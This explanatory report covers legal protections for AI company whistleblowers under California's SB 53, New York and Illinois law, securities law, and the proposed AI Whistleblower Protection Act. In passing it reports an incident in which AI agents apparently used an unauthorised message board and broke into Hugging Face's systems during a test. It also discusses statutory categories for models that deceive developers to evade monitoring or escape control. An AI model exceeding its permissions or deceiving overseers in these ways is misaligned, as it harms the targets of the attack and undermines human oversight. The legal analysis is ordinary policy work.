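Few good figures exist on how many AI employees have kept a serious concern to themselves. The AI Whistleblowing Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people who want to speak up inside AI companies, tried to find out what employees think by running a campaign that asked staff at one AI company whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels. Karl Koch, the nonprofit's founder, told Transformer that the company responded with a cease-and-desist letter. He would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

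Even without legal threats, a survey by a whistleblowing group would be hard to interpret. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 employees are afraid to report a danger. If 5% of the frightened employees and 1% of the others answer the survey, 50 of the 140 respondents will be frightened, or 36%, although the true share is 10%. If frightened employees instead suspect that their employer will find out, and only 0.5% of them answer while the others still respond at 1%, the survey result will be too low, at about 5%. Nobody can tell which error is larger without knowing who declined to answer and why.

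Open letters are no substitute for reports of specific dangers. Wang guessed that the 1,386 people who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development made up 8 to 10% of all employees at frontier developers. The rest may have disagreed, been busy or been afraid. The letter did not point to a danger in any particular system, so signing it was probably much less frightening than reporting a problem that managers wanted to keep quiet. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of how many employees would report such a problem.

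A useful survey would ask employees whether they had seen anything seriously unsafe in the past year, whom they told, and, if they told nobody, what stopped them. An independent body would have to run it with the companies' cooperation, so that it could reach all staff and promise them anonymity.

### What company policies promise

OpenAI was the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. In its AI Safety Index of July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, found that only OpenAI, of seven companies, had published its policy in full. Anthropic was about to publish one in late 2025, according to Transformer. It had already made some whistleblowing commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. Publishing a policy lets outsiders criticise it but does not show that it works.

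The companies differ most clearly in who receives a report. OpenAI's channels run through its legal team. Transformer calls this a major conflict of interest, because the same lawyers would defend the company if the report led to a lawsuit or an investigation. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy directed reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of making sure the company follows the policy. This bypasses the lawyers, but reports still go to management, since co-founders have held the post.

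Anthropic also promised a route to the board when a report concerns the officer's own conduct. OpenAI has a board committee on safety and security, and Balesni says he discussed his proposal with a board member, but an informal conversation is a weak substitute for a right of appeal. On paper, Anthropic's arrangement looks better, but it is also narrower, because it covers only breaches of the policy itself. An employee who thinks the company is following the policy but the policy is too weak would have nothing to report under it.

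Both companies let people report anonymously. Anonymity protects an employee much less in a small team. If only five people saw a test result, an anonymous report about it leaves the company with five suspects. The restrictions on access that reduce the number of potential whistleblowers therefore also make each of them easier to identify.

Former employees are in a better position than they were in early 2024. OpenAI has voided their non-disparagement terms, and Anthropic promised in 2024 that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists. OpenAI's policy gives current employees few specific guarantees, according to Transformer. Most of its staff are employed at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and they could lose large future payouts if it does.

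Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required more than these voluntary promises. Large frontier developers must give certain safety staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the person who made the report every month, so an employee who gets no update knows that the company is breaking the law. Developers must also inform officers and directors every quarter.

Koch wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and how they resolve them. OpenAI had not committed to this when he spoke to Transformer. These figures would give outsiders some idea of how often companies heed warnings. If a company with several thousand employees disclosed that it had received no safety concerns in a year, its employees probably did not trust the reporting channel.

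### When confidentiality is justified

AI companies have good reasons to keep some secrets. On October 13, 2026, the Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer whom it accuses of hiding an audio recorder in an executive meeting room. According to court filings described by UA.News, he had also used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' trips to Saudi Arabia. OpenAI also says an employee who went back to Apple had sent more than 100 confidential files about unreleased hardware to personal accounts, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it*. Apple said its investigation had found no confidential OpenAI information. Neither case involves whistleblowing, but a company that has dealt with both will naturally worry when employees use disappearing messages to talk to outsiders.

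An employee's public warning could cause the harm it describes if it included the exact method for getting a model to help with a pathogen. OpenAI's research leaders also wrote that they "cannot do the work in front of us without a high degree of trust". This concern is reasonable, because engineers who expect their notes to be leaked to the press will write fewer candid ones, leaving less for investigators to find later. But employees who expect the company to inspect their personal phones may also become less candid.

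The need to protect secrets does not justify a non-disparagement agreement, because a company can forbid employees to reveal its secrets without forbidding them to call it reckless. Nor does it justify hiding the agreement's existence, since knowing about it would not help a competitor or a foreign spy.

Confidentiality is also a poor reason to keep information from government officials. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already works with unreleased models, so the government can handle at least some of the companies' secrets. Giving confidential material to an official creates some risk of a leak, but much less than posting it online.

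It is difficult to decide whether the law should protect disclosures to outside safety groups. Nolan reports that Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research organisation LawAI, wrote on X that he knew of no law protecting the disclosures OpenAI's researchers reportedly made to such groups, and that there probably shouldn't be one. Such a law would let any employee send a company's most valuable designs to a sympathetic organisation, and the company would have no say in whether that organisation could keep them safe. But groups like METR often understand frontier models better than the officials who would receive a protected report.

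Anthropic's agreement with METR is one attempt at a compromise. Employees should share information with METR's embedded staff, except in certain categories, including model architectures, that the company considers especially likely to leak. The rule is much clearer than anything OpenAI's three researchers say they had, but it could exclude the subject they were worried about. An engineer who thinks a new architecture will make a model impossible to monitor could not explain the design to METR. She might still be able to report its effect, for example that the company's monitors catch half as many rule violations as before, and METR could ask to test that without seeing the design.

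## Which reports the law protects

An engineer who tells a government agency that her company's new model has become dangerously hard to monitor has fairly good legal protection in New York but much less in California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters. New York protects reports of a serious danger to the public even if nobody has broken a law, while California's general whistleblower statute protects only reports of legal violations.

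Federal law would probably not protect an AI engineer who reported a risk. Congress has protected private sector whistleblowers one industry or subject at a time, as LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains, and it has passed statutes for railway workers and food workers but none for AI workers. The engineer could use a federal law on another subject, such as securities fraud, but only if that law covered her report.

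### The main statutes

| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Standard of belief | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | A violation of a statute, rule or regulation | Government agencies; a supervisor; a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it | Reasonable cause to believe | Damages, attorney's fees, civil penalty of up to $10,000 |
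| SB 53 (California Labor Code 1107.1) | Frontier developers' employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk; a violation of SB 53's transparency rules | California's attorney general; federal authorities; a supervisor; a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct it | Reasonable cause to believe | Civil action, early injunction, attorney's fees |
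| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees; individual independent contractors | A violation of law; a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor; public bodies, usually after trying to tell the employer | Reasonable belief | Reinstatement, back pay, attorney's fees, civil penalty of up to $10,000, sometimes punitive damages |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | A violation of law; a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | Government agencies; supervisors, officers and directors | Good faith belief | Reinstatement, back pay, damages, attorney's fees |
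| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 806 | Employees of listed companies, their consolidated subsidiaries and their contractors | Mail, wire, bank or securities fraud; a breach of SEC rules; other federal shareholder fraud | Federal regulators and law enforcement; Congress; a supervisor | Reasonable belief | Reinstatement, back pay, compensation for other losses |
| Dodd-Frank Act | People who have reported to the SEC in writing, at listed or private companies | A possible violation of securities law | The SEC | Reasonable belief | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal costs |
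| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Any individual | Trade secrets that bear on a suspected violation of law | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence | Sole purpose of reporting or investigating the suspected violation | Immunity from trade-secret liability, but no protection from dismissal |

Most of these laws use some version of the reasonable belief standard, which protects a mistaken report if a person in the reporter's position could reasonably have believed it. Courts take training into account, so an evaluator who overlooks an obvious flaw in her own test may find it harder to qualify for protection than a salesman who repeats what she told him. Illinois requires only a good-faith belief, which should help an honest employee who has misread the evidence.

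Under both California statutes and Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee must also show that her report contributed to the employer's decision to punish her. The employer then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the report. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that a Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that California also presumes retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected reports, though the employer can rebut this presumption.

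These rules are generous, but they apply only to someone who has made a protected disclosure. Neither California statute lists journalists or outside safety organisations among the people an employee may tell, so the messages that OpenAI's three dismissed researchers exchanged with Greenblatt at Redwood Research would probably not have qualified, whatever they contained.

### Dangers that break no law

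In the 1990s an inspector at Ralee Engineering, a California maker of aircraft parts, complained to his managers that the company was shipping parts that had failed inspection. The company later dismissed him. In 1998 the California Supreme Court let him sue under the common law rule against dismissals that violate public policy, because federal aviation regulations showed that the safety of aircraft parts was public policy. An AI evaluator who complains about a model that failed a safety test usually has no such regulation to cite.

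The central gap in the law is that it does not protect employees who report dangers that break no law or regulation. The risks that worried the signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter "weren't illegal yet", as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch put it in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a model after its own tests show that someone who makes a little effort to get round its safeguards can get extremely effective help making a bioweapon. Section 1102.5 does not protect an employee who reports the release unless it breaks some law or regulation.

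California courts have made the requirement somewhat easier to meet. The employee can be mistaken about the violation, and since a 2023 decision by the state's Supreme Court, her report can qualify even if the person she tells already knows about it. That helps employees at AI companies, where managers have often seen the same test results. But the courts have refused to protect employees who merely disagree with a debatable policy, and a company could describe many arguments about whether to release a model as policy disagreements.

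SB 53 narrows the gap by making some of a company's own promises legally binding. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. If the framework rules out releasing a model that gives expert help with a bioweapon, and the company releases one anyway, the evaluator has a violation to report. The statute also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, a developer can reduce its legal exposure by promising less, so employees at a company with a vaguer framework may have fewer violations to report.

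New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has no whistleblower section. It imposes duties on frontier developers, which gives employees more violations to report, but section 740 already protects reports of both violations and dangers that break no law. Illinois's frontier safety law, SB 315, also adds violations to report, since any breach of it would be a violation of state law under the Illinois Whistleblower Act, but an employee there can report a dangerous model without finding a breach. New duties help most in states like California, where an employee's protection usually depends on a violation.

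### How serious the danger must be

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" protects warnings of concrete, serious harm even where no law has been broken. Congress used it for federal employees decades ago, and courts have since interpreted it. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. A vague fear about the distant future would do badly on all three factors unless the possible harm was enormous, and even then it might not be specific enough.

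An evaluator with a result can meet this test more easily than a researcher with a forecast. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone describes a clearly substantial danger, but it does not identify a particular model or how that model would kill people. An evaluator who reports that a named model gave working instructions for a nerve agent in 14 of 20 attempts has a much stronger case, but she may not be able to say how likely anyone is to use them. A court would have to decide how much that matters.

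SB 53 uses nearly the same words but adds conditions. The danger must result from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident or course of conduct will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

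Some grave dangers fall outside that definition. LawAI gives the example of a model that provides effective guidance on using conventional explosives in terrorist attacks. Such attacks could kill hundreds of people, but conventional explosives are not on the list. A model that was certain to cause 40 deaths would also fall short, while one with a small but material chance of causing 60 could qualify. LawAI's example addressed an earlier draft of SB 53, which set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries and covered contractors as well as employees. The final law lowered the threshold but covers fewer people, and the exclusion of contractors may well matter more than the lower threshold.

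The attack on Hugging Face shows how these definitions might apply. Suppose one of OpenAI's responders had told a federal agency on June 28 that agents were using an unauthorised message board and that the test was continuing. Under SB 53 he would have needed reasonable cause to believe that this posed a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and the message board would have been weak evidence of that. The New York test would have been easier to meet, but still doubtful, because breaking into a company's computers does not obviously endanger public health or safety. After July 11 he would have had a stronger case under section 1102.5, since he could have argued that the break-in violated computer crime laws, but by then his report would have been too late to prevent the attack.

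### An evaluator who tells the government

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator at a private frontier developer in San Francisco finds that a new model gives expert help with a biological weapon. Her managers decide to release the model, which no rule forbids. She tells CAISI, the federal office that tests frontier models by agreement with developers, and the company fires her.

Section 1102.5 does not cover her, because she has no violation to report. SB 53 probably covers her, because her job is to assess this kind of risk, the danger is on the statute's list, and CAISI is presumably a "federal authority". She can ask a court for an early order to stop the retaliation, which could help her more than damages several years later.

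Small changes in the facts could remove her protection under SB 53. If she had found that the model helped with conventional explosives, the statute would no longer cover the danger. If she trained models instead of evaluating them, she would probably not be a covered employee, even if she had seen the same test result. She could also lose protection by telling California's Office of Emergency Services instead of CAISI, because the attorney general is the only state official on the statute's list. That seems perverse, since the company itself must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services.

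In New York, section 740 would probably protect her in all of these versions. The state's definition of a public body is wide enough to include CAISI, and her job title does not matter. She would normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer first, with exceptions that include an imminent and serious danger to the public. Illinois would also protect her. Texas would give her very little protection, because its courts let private employers dismiss people for almost any reason, with a narrow exception for someone dismissed solely for refusing to commit a crime. LawAI notes that the common law varies widely between states and that even a lawyer often cannot predict whether it will protect a particular report.

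New York's law covers independent contractors, but neither California statute does. A company cannot avoid the California statutes just by calling a worker a contractor, because state law presumes that most workers are employees and makes the company prove otherwise. An evaluator employed by an organisation like METR does not work for the developer, but the developer can still punish her by cutting off her access to the model or ending its agreement with her organisation. State employment laws mostly do not cover such retaliation, even though embedded evaluators are among the people most likely to notice a danger early.

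### What changes when a developer's shares are listed

Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley applies to companies with registered securities or a duty to file regular reports with the SEC. It covers an AI developer's employees once the developer lists on a stock market, as Anthropic has filed to do. It would not protect the San Francisco evaluator if her report were only about safety, because releasing a dangerous model is not in itself a fraud on shareholders.

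The employee's position improves if the company has told investors something she knows is false. If its prospectus falsely says that it holds back any model that fails its biological weapons tests, she might reasonably believe that it has misled shareholders about something important to them, and a report about that would be protected. The SEC would be a safer place to report it than CAISI, because Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports to a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency and CAISI is not a regulator. However, the SEC knows far less about biological weapons.

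The Dodd-Frank Act already covers employees of private developers who report a possible securities violation to the SEC. But the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the act's protection against retaliation applies only to people who went to the SEC before their employer retaliated. An employee of a private company who tells only her manager that investors are being misled has no claim under Dodd-Frank. Once the company is listed, Sarbanes-Oxley protects that internal report too. This is probably the most useful change for employees, since many whistleblowers raise a problem with their superiors first. Employees have only 180 days to file a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint with the Labor Department, but the company cannot force them into private arbitration under an agreement they signed before the dispute.

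If an AI company is publicly listed, the law may also protect its outside evaluators. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that section 806 protects employees of a listed company's private contractors. The case involved employees of advisers to mutual funds, and it is less certain how far the ruling extends to other contractors, or to an organisation that tests models without being paid.

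Early cases under section 806 show that an employee's protection can depend on how the law defines a covered employer. Gitau and colleagues report that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many of them because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, eight years after passing it.

### Trade secrets

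An employee who is protected from dismissal can still be sued for disclosing a trade secret. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. At an AI company this could include a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its training methods and perhaps its safety test results. Wrongfully disclosing a trade secret violates state and federal law and can be a crime.

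Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, provided they do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The evaluator in New York has a right to warn a public body about a danger that breaks no law, but this immunity does not clearly cover trade secrets she includes in the warning. A court might well refuse to punish her for a confidential report to the government. She could also leave out the model's design and describe only what it did, but that would make it harder for an official to judge whether she is right.

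Confidentiality agreements create a similar problem. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce them against whistleblowers, LawAI notes, but an employee cannot count on that when deciding whether to speak. Both California statutes forbid employers from using rules or policies to prevent protected disclosures, and SB 53 expressly covers contracts. An agreement can still deter someone whose warning falls outside those statutes.

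### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The US Senate's proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover warnings about dangers in every state, even when no law has been broken. A current or former employee or independent contractor could report an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". An AI violation is a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. A security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art system. The bill would have covered the OpenAI employees who warned for years that foreign governments could too easily access the company's code.

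The bill covers employers beyond frontier developers. It defines an employer as anyone in commerce who pays people for work, and its definition of artificial intelligence includes most systems that learn from data, though not common products with AI built in, such as word processors. A nurse could use the bill to report a hospital's dangerous diagnostic system.

Protected reports could go to the attorney general, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or someone else working for the employer with authority to address the problem. CAISI again does not clearly qualify, because it is not a regulator. Leopold Aschenbrenner's warning to OpenAI's board might not have qualified either, since an outside director may not count as someone working for the company. Congress could settle both points by adding a few words.

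An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. The remedies are reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The bill offers no reward for a successful warning. No contract could waive its protections, and an employer could not make her go to arbitration or mediation first.

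Under the bill, an employee can go to court only after complaining to the Labor Department. The bill borrows the procedure for those complaints from a law for airline workers, which sets a deadline of 90 days, so an employee who waited a year before seeing a lawyer could lose her claim. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year period for filing a claim, but in the bill's text that limit applies to court cases. The bill would also bar a court case brought more than three years after the employee learned the relevant facts. Gitau and colleagues take the later of the three-year and six-year limits to apply, which would explain why there is also an absolute limit of ten years, but the bill does not include that rule.

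### Gaps in the bill

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want Congress to strengthen it. Their most important objection is to the words "failure to appropriately respond". Federal employees have to show only that they reported a substantial and specific danger. Under the bill, an AI employee would also have to address the company's response, and the company could point to a cosmetic measure as proof that it had acted. Gitau and colleagues call this a double burden of proof, which is a slight overstatement because the employee would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. But the wording is a serious problem for the first person to raise an alarm. When an evaluator tells her manager about a danger that nobody else has noticed, the company has not yet failed to respond to it, so a court that read the phrase literally could decide that her report was not protected.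 Deleting the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues recommend, would remove the problem with little downside.

The bill also leaves out evaluators who work for outside organisations and have no contract of their own with the developer. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. This is the best of their proposals for expanding coverage, particularly now that OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies. The remedies would need some thought, since double back pay does little for an evaluator who never lost her salary. A court could instead order the developer to restore her access.

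They are right that the bill's text leaves out violations of state law. That omission matters more to someone working in Texas for a company that has to comply with California's SB 53 than to an employee in California, where section 1102.5 already protects reports that a company has broken that law.

The bill does not name equity, which is a bigger omission. Median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity, according to self-reported figures cited by Gitau and colleagues. Double back pay for a year out of work would be roughly $480,000 to $620,000 if a court excluded equity, and over $1.1 million if it included equity, before any rise in the share price. Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably allows some recovery of lost equity, but the case law is unsettled. If the bill named equity, an employee would know what she could recover before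 she decided to speak.

An employee on a work visa can lose the right to stay in the country along with her job. The bill does not mention immigration status, and an award of back pay would arrive long after she had to leave. Gitau and colleagues propose giving her permission to work and a stay of removal for up to two years while her complaint is pending. That would protect people who might otherwise never speak, but it could attract weak complaints from workers whose visas were about to expire. The government would therefore need to check the evidence early. A more modest rule in New York treats threatening to report a whistleblower to the immigration authorities as retaliation.

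Gitau and colleagues also want judges to be able to protect an employee's job while her case is pending. The airline procedure may already do some of this, because it lets the Labor Department order reinstatement once it finds reasonable cause, even if the employer objects. They also go further than the bill on penalties, proposing fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation. A company with $5 billion in revenue could pay $50 million, compared with the $10,000 civil penalty in California. They would also forbid agreements that discourage protected reports, as the SEC's Rule 21F-17 does, so that the government could act before an employer had retaliated against anyone.

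Gitau and colleagues' most controversial proposal would protect some disclosures to the public. An employee could go to the press if official channels had failed, if she reasonably believed that using them would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. They call this unprecedented in the United States, but federal employees already have a version of it. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to remove marshals from certain flights during a terrorist threat. The exception for imminent danger is the easiest to defend. The futility exception is much looser, because an employee whose managers have already rejected her argument could often say that reporting to them again would be futile.

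### The case against broader protection

The main argument against broad protection is that it could expose companies' secrets. LawAI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring someone who knew them. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. This is a good reason to limit whom an employee may tell, but a much weaker reason to limit what she may tell a government official in confidence.

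The bill already protects only reports made to the government, Congress or the company itself, and it may even be too cautious about secrets. It protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, and the immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only reports of a suspected violation of law. The bill defines a failure to respond to a danger as an "AI violation" but does not make it illegal. A company could therefore argue that an employee who revealed a trade secret while reporting a danger that broke no law had acted unlawfully and lost her protection. Congress could prevent this by extending the immunity to every report that the bill protects.

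Another legitimate worry for employers is that someone who expects to be dismissed for poor work could file a safety report first. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. Gitau and colleagues want to add to the bill a presumption of retaliation within 90 days, which would make this tactic more attractive. A company that keeps proper records of an employee's performance should usually win, but only after paying lawyers, and a small firm may prefer to settle. Because the bill covers nearly every employer that uses AI, most of these cases would have nothing to do with frontier models.

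An evaluator may also think a 1% chance of a serious accident is too high when her managers have considered the same evidence and accepted the risk. Protecting her report means only that she keeps her job after telling someone in government. She doesn't get to decide what risk is acceptable, because the company can still go ahead with the release and an agency can ignore her. Protection seems a small burden in return for the information, as long as the danger is specific enough for an official to investigate.

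### The bill's progress in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Representative Jay Obernolte, who later co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, co-sponsored the House version. In June 2025, 22 groups wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy, whose committee has jurisdiction over the bill, to support it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office.

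In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block. Legal 500 reports the attempt but does not say who objected or why. Republican senators blocked two AI safety bills that month, according to Lau and colleagues, and Grassley's may have been one of them. His bill was still pending on November 5.

A bill that cannot get its own vote can still become law as part of the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were trying at the start of December to attach restrictions on chip exports to the version for fiscal year 2027. If the whistleblower bill does not pass in some form before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Its prospects may then be better than those of most AI legislation, because it has Republican sponsors and needs no new regulator.

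States have also had trouble protecting AI whistleblowers. A Utah bill that would have given them a right to sue passed a House committee without dissent in 2026. It died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill would also have required safety plans and incident reports from large developers, so the White House may have opposed it for reasons other than its whistleblower protections.

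The wider federal bills could affect whistleblowers by blocking state laws whose violations employees can now report. The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that the FRONTIER Act came from, would suspend state AI rules for three years but exempt general laws on subjects such as consumer protection and civil rights, Saxena reports. Section 1102.5 is an employment law that applies to every industry, so it would probably survive. SB 53 is more exposed. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. Even if SB 53's ban on retaliation survived, employees could no longer base a protected report on violations of transparency duties that the state could not enforce.

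Federal duties would restore some of the protection California employees lost, because section 1102.5 also covers reports that a company has broken federal law. Representative Lori Trahan's revision of November 19, which leaves stricter state laws in place, would avoid much of that loss. If Congress instead overrides the state duties and enacts weaker ones, an evaluator in San Francisco could lose protection even if the whistleblower statutes don't change.

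## Where an employee can report a safety concern

An evaluator at a US AI company who finds that a model gives expert help with a biological weapon can report it to the company, to outside experts or to government officials. The outsiders best able to understand her report have no power over the company, and the officials who have some power have few staff who could interpret a test result. Only the company clearly has both the expertise and the authority to act, but she is worried about the company's own decision.

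| Recipient | Confidentiality | What the recipient can do | What is known of its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Anonymous channel for certain staff at large developers | Fix the problem or stop the work | Companies publish almost no figures |
| California's attorney general | Some protection on the state hotline | Investigate and sue over violations of law | First summary due January 1, 2027 |
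| California's Office of Emergency Services | Confidential portal | Review the report and pass it on | First summary due January 1, 2027 |
| New York's AI office | Confidential | Make rules and enforce some duties | Opens in January 2027 |
| CAISI | No published procedure | Test a model if the developer agrees | No known reports from individuals |
| Congress | Depends on the office | Members can ask questions; committees can issue subpoenas | Former employees have testified |
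| European AI Office | Encrypted tool that accepts anonymous reports | Demand documents, fine a company, restrict a model in the EU | No known figures |
| Journalists | Depends on the journalist | Publish | Frequent in 2026 |

### The company's own channel

An internal report can work faster than any other, because the person who receives it may be able to stop a test the same day. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. To use it, safety staff need only believe in good faith that the company is creating a serious danger from a catastrophic risk or breaking the statute.

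A retaliation claim still depends on reasonable cause. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), points out that an employee could therefore use the anonymous reporting channel as the law intends and still have no claim if the company identified and punished her. LawAI adds that SB 53 does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify who made an anonymous report.

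The statute requires a "reasonable" channel but does not define the word, so a company could apparently have its own lawyers run it. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to include it in that person's quarterly update, but the statute doesn't clearly prohibit including it. Before reporting suspicions about a senior executive, an employee has good reason to ask who will read the report.

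### California's attorney general

Employees covered by SB 53 can report the same concerns to California's attorney general through a whistleblower hotline that the state already ran for other industries. Only the attorney general can sue a large developer for violating SB 53's transparency rules, for up to $1 million per violation. If the company has broken no law, LawAI sees no clear mandate for the attorney general to intervene. He can still send the report to the governor, the Legislature, the federal government or another state agency after considering the risk to trade secrets and security.

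The law that created the hotline requires officials to keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review, so LawAI is too pessimistic about the hotline when it says that the state's external channels have no requirements for anonymity or confidentiality. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. Even with both rules, the employer could still find out who made the report, particularly if the case goes to court.

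Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* argues that it is unclear whether "attorney general" in SB 53 means California's or the US one. This should matter little in practice. The statute requires the attorney general to report to California's Legislature on the disclosures, which only makes sense for the state official, and the US attorney general would count as a "federal authority" anyway.

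Outsiders can detect some violations, such as a missing document. In September 2026, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). An employee is more useful when the company has published a document that she knows is false.

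### California's Office of Emergency Services

The Office of Emergency Services takes reports of critical safety incidents from developers and from members of the public, who can use the same confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. An employee can report as a member of the public. She has to give the date, a short description, her reasons for thinking that the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

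1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

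Only the fourth can apply before anyone is harmed. State officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). No one had died or been injured, so for the attack to qualify, officials would have had to find that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

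Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have covered incidents in which a model acted without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face attack would have been more likely to qualify under that wording. In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

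A developer has 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, which gives employees a reason to wait before going to the office themselves. SB 53 does not list the office as a recipient for warnings about catastrophic risk, but California's general whistleblower law protects an employee who tells it about a violation. On day 5, the company may not have broken any law, because it still has ten days to report. On day 16, an employee who reasonably believes that the company has not reported the incident can report that failure as a violation and is much better protected. An employee covered by SB 53 can avoid the wait by going to the attorney general if the danger is serious enough.

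The office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. This makes sense because anyone can use the portal to complain about a chatbot, but an engineer's report could go unreviewed along with those complaints. The office could fix this by asking people whether they have worked for the developer and first reading the reports from those who have. According to LawAI, the office has no clear power to make a company change anything.

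Nobody has published how many reports either California office has received. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the emergency office's first annual report to the Legislature as due on January 1, 2027, and SB 53 sets the same date for the attorney general's report on employees' disclosures. Both will contain only anonymised, aggregated information about reports that officials have reviewed, so California's first official count of critical safety incidents may leave out the best-known AI incident of 2026.

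### New York's new office

New York's RAISE Act creates an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office must let developers and the public report critical safety incidents, and the form has fields for the same four items as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* notes that the office will enforce some duties of large developers and the state attorney general will enforce others.

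Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report an incident from when they determine, or reasonably believe, that one has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they will have 24 hours, the same as in California. The 72-hour deadline could help employees as well as officials, because a company that delays will be in violation by the fourth day, rather than the sixteenth as in California. The department already requires banks to report certain cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, so its staff know how to follow up on late reports, even if they have never assessed a frontier model.

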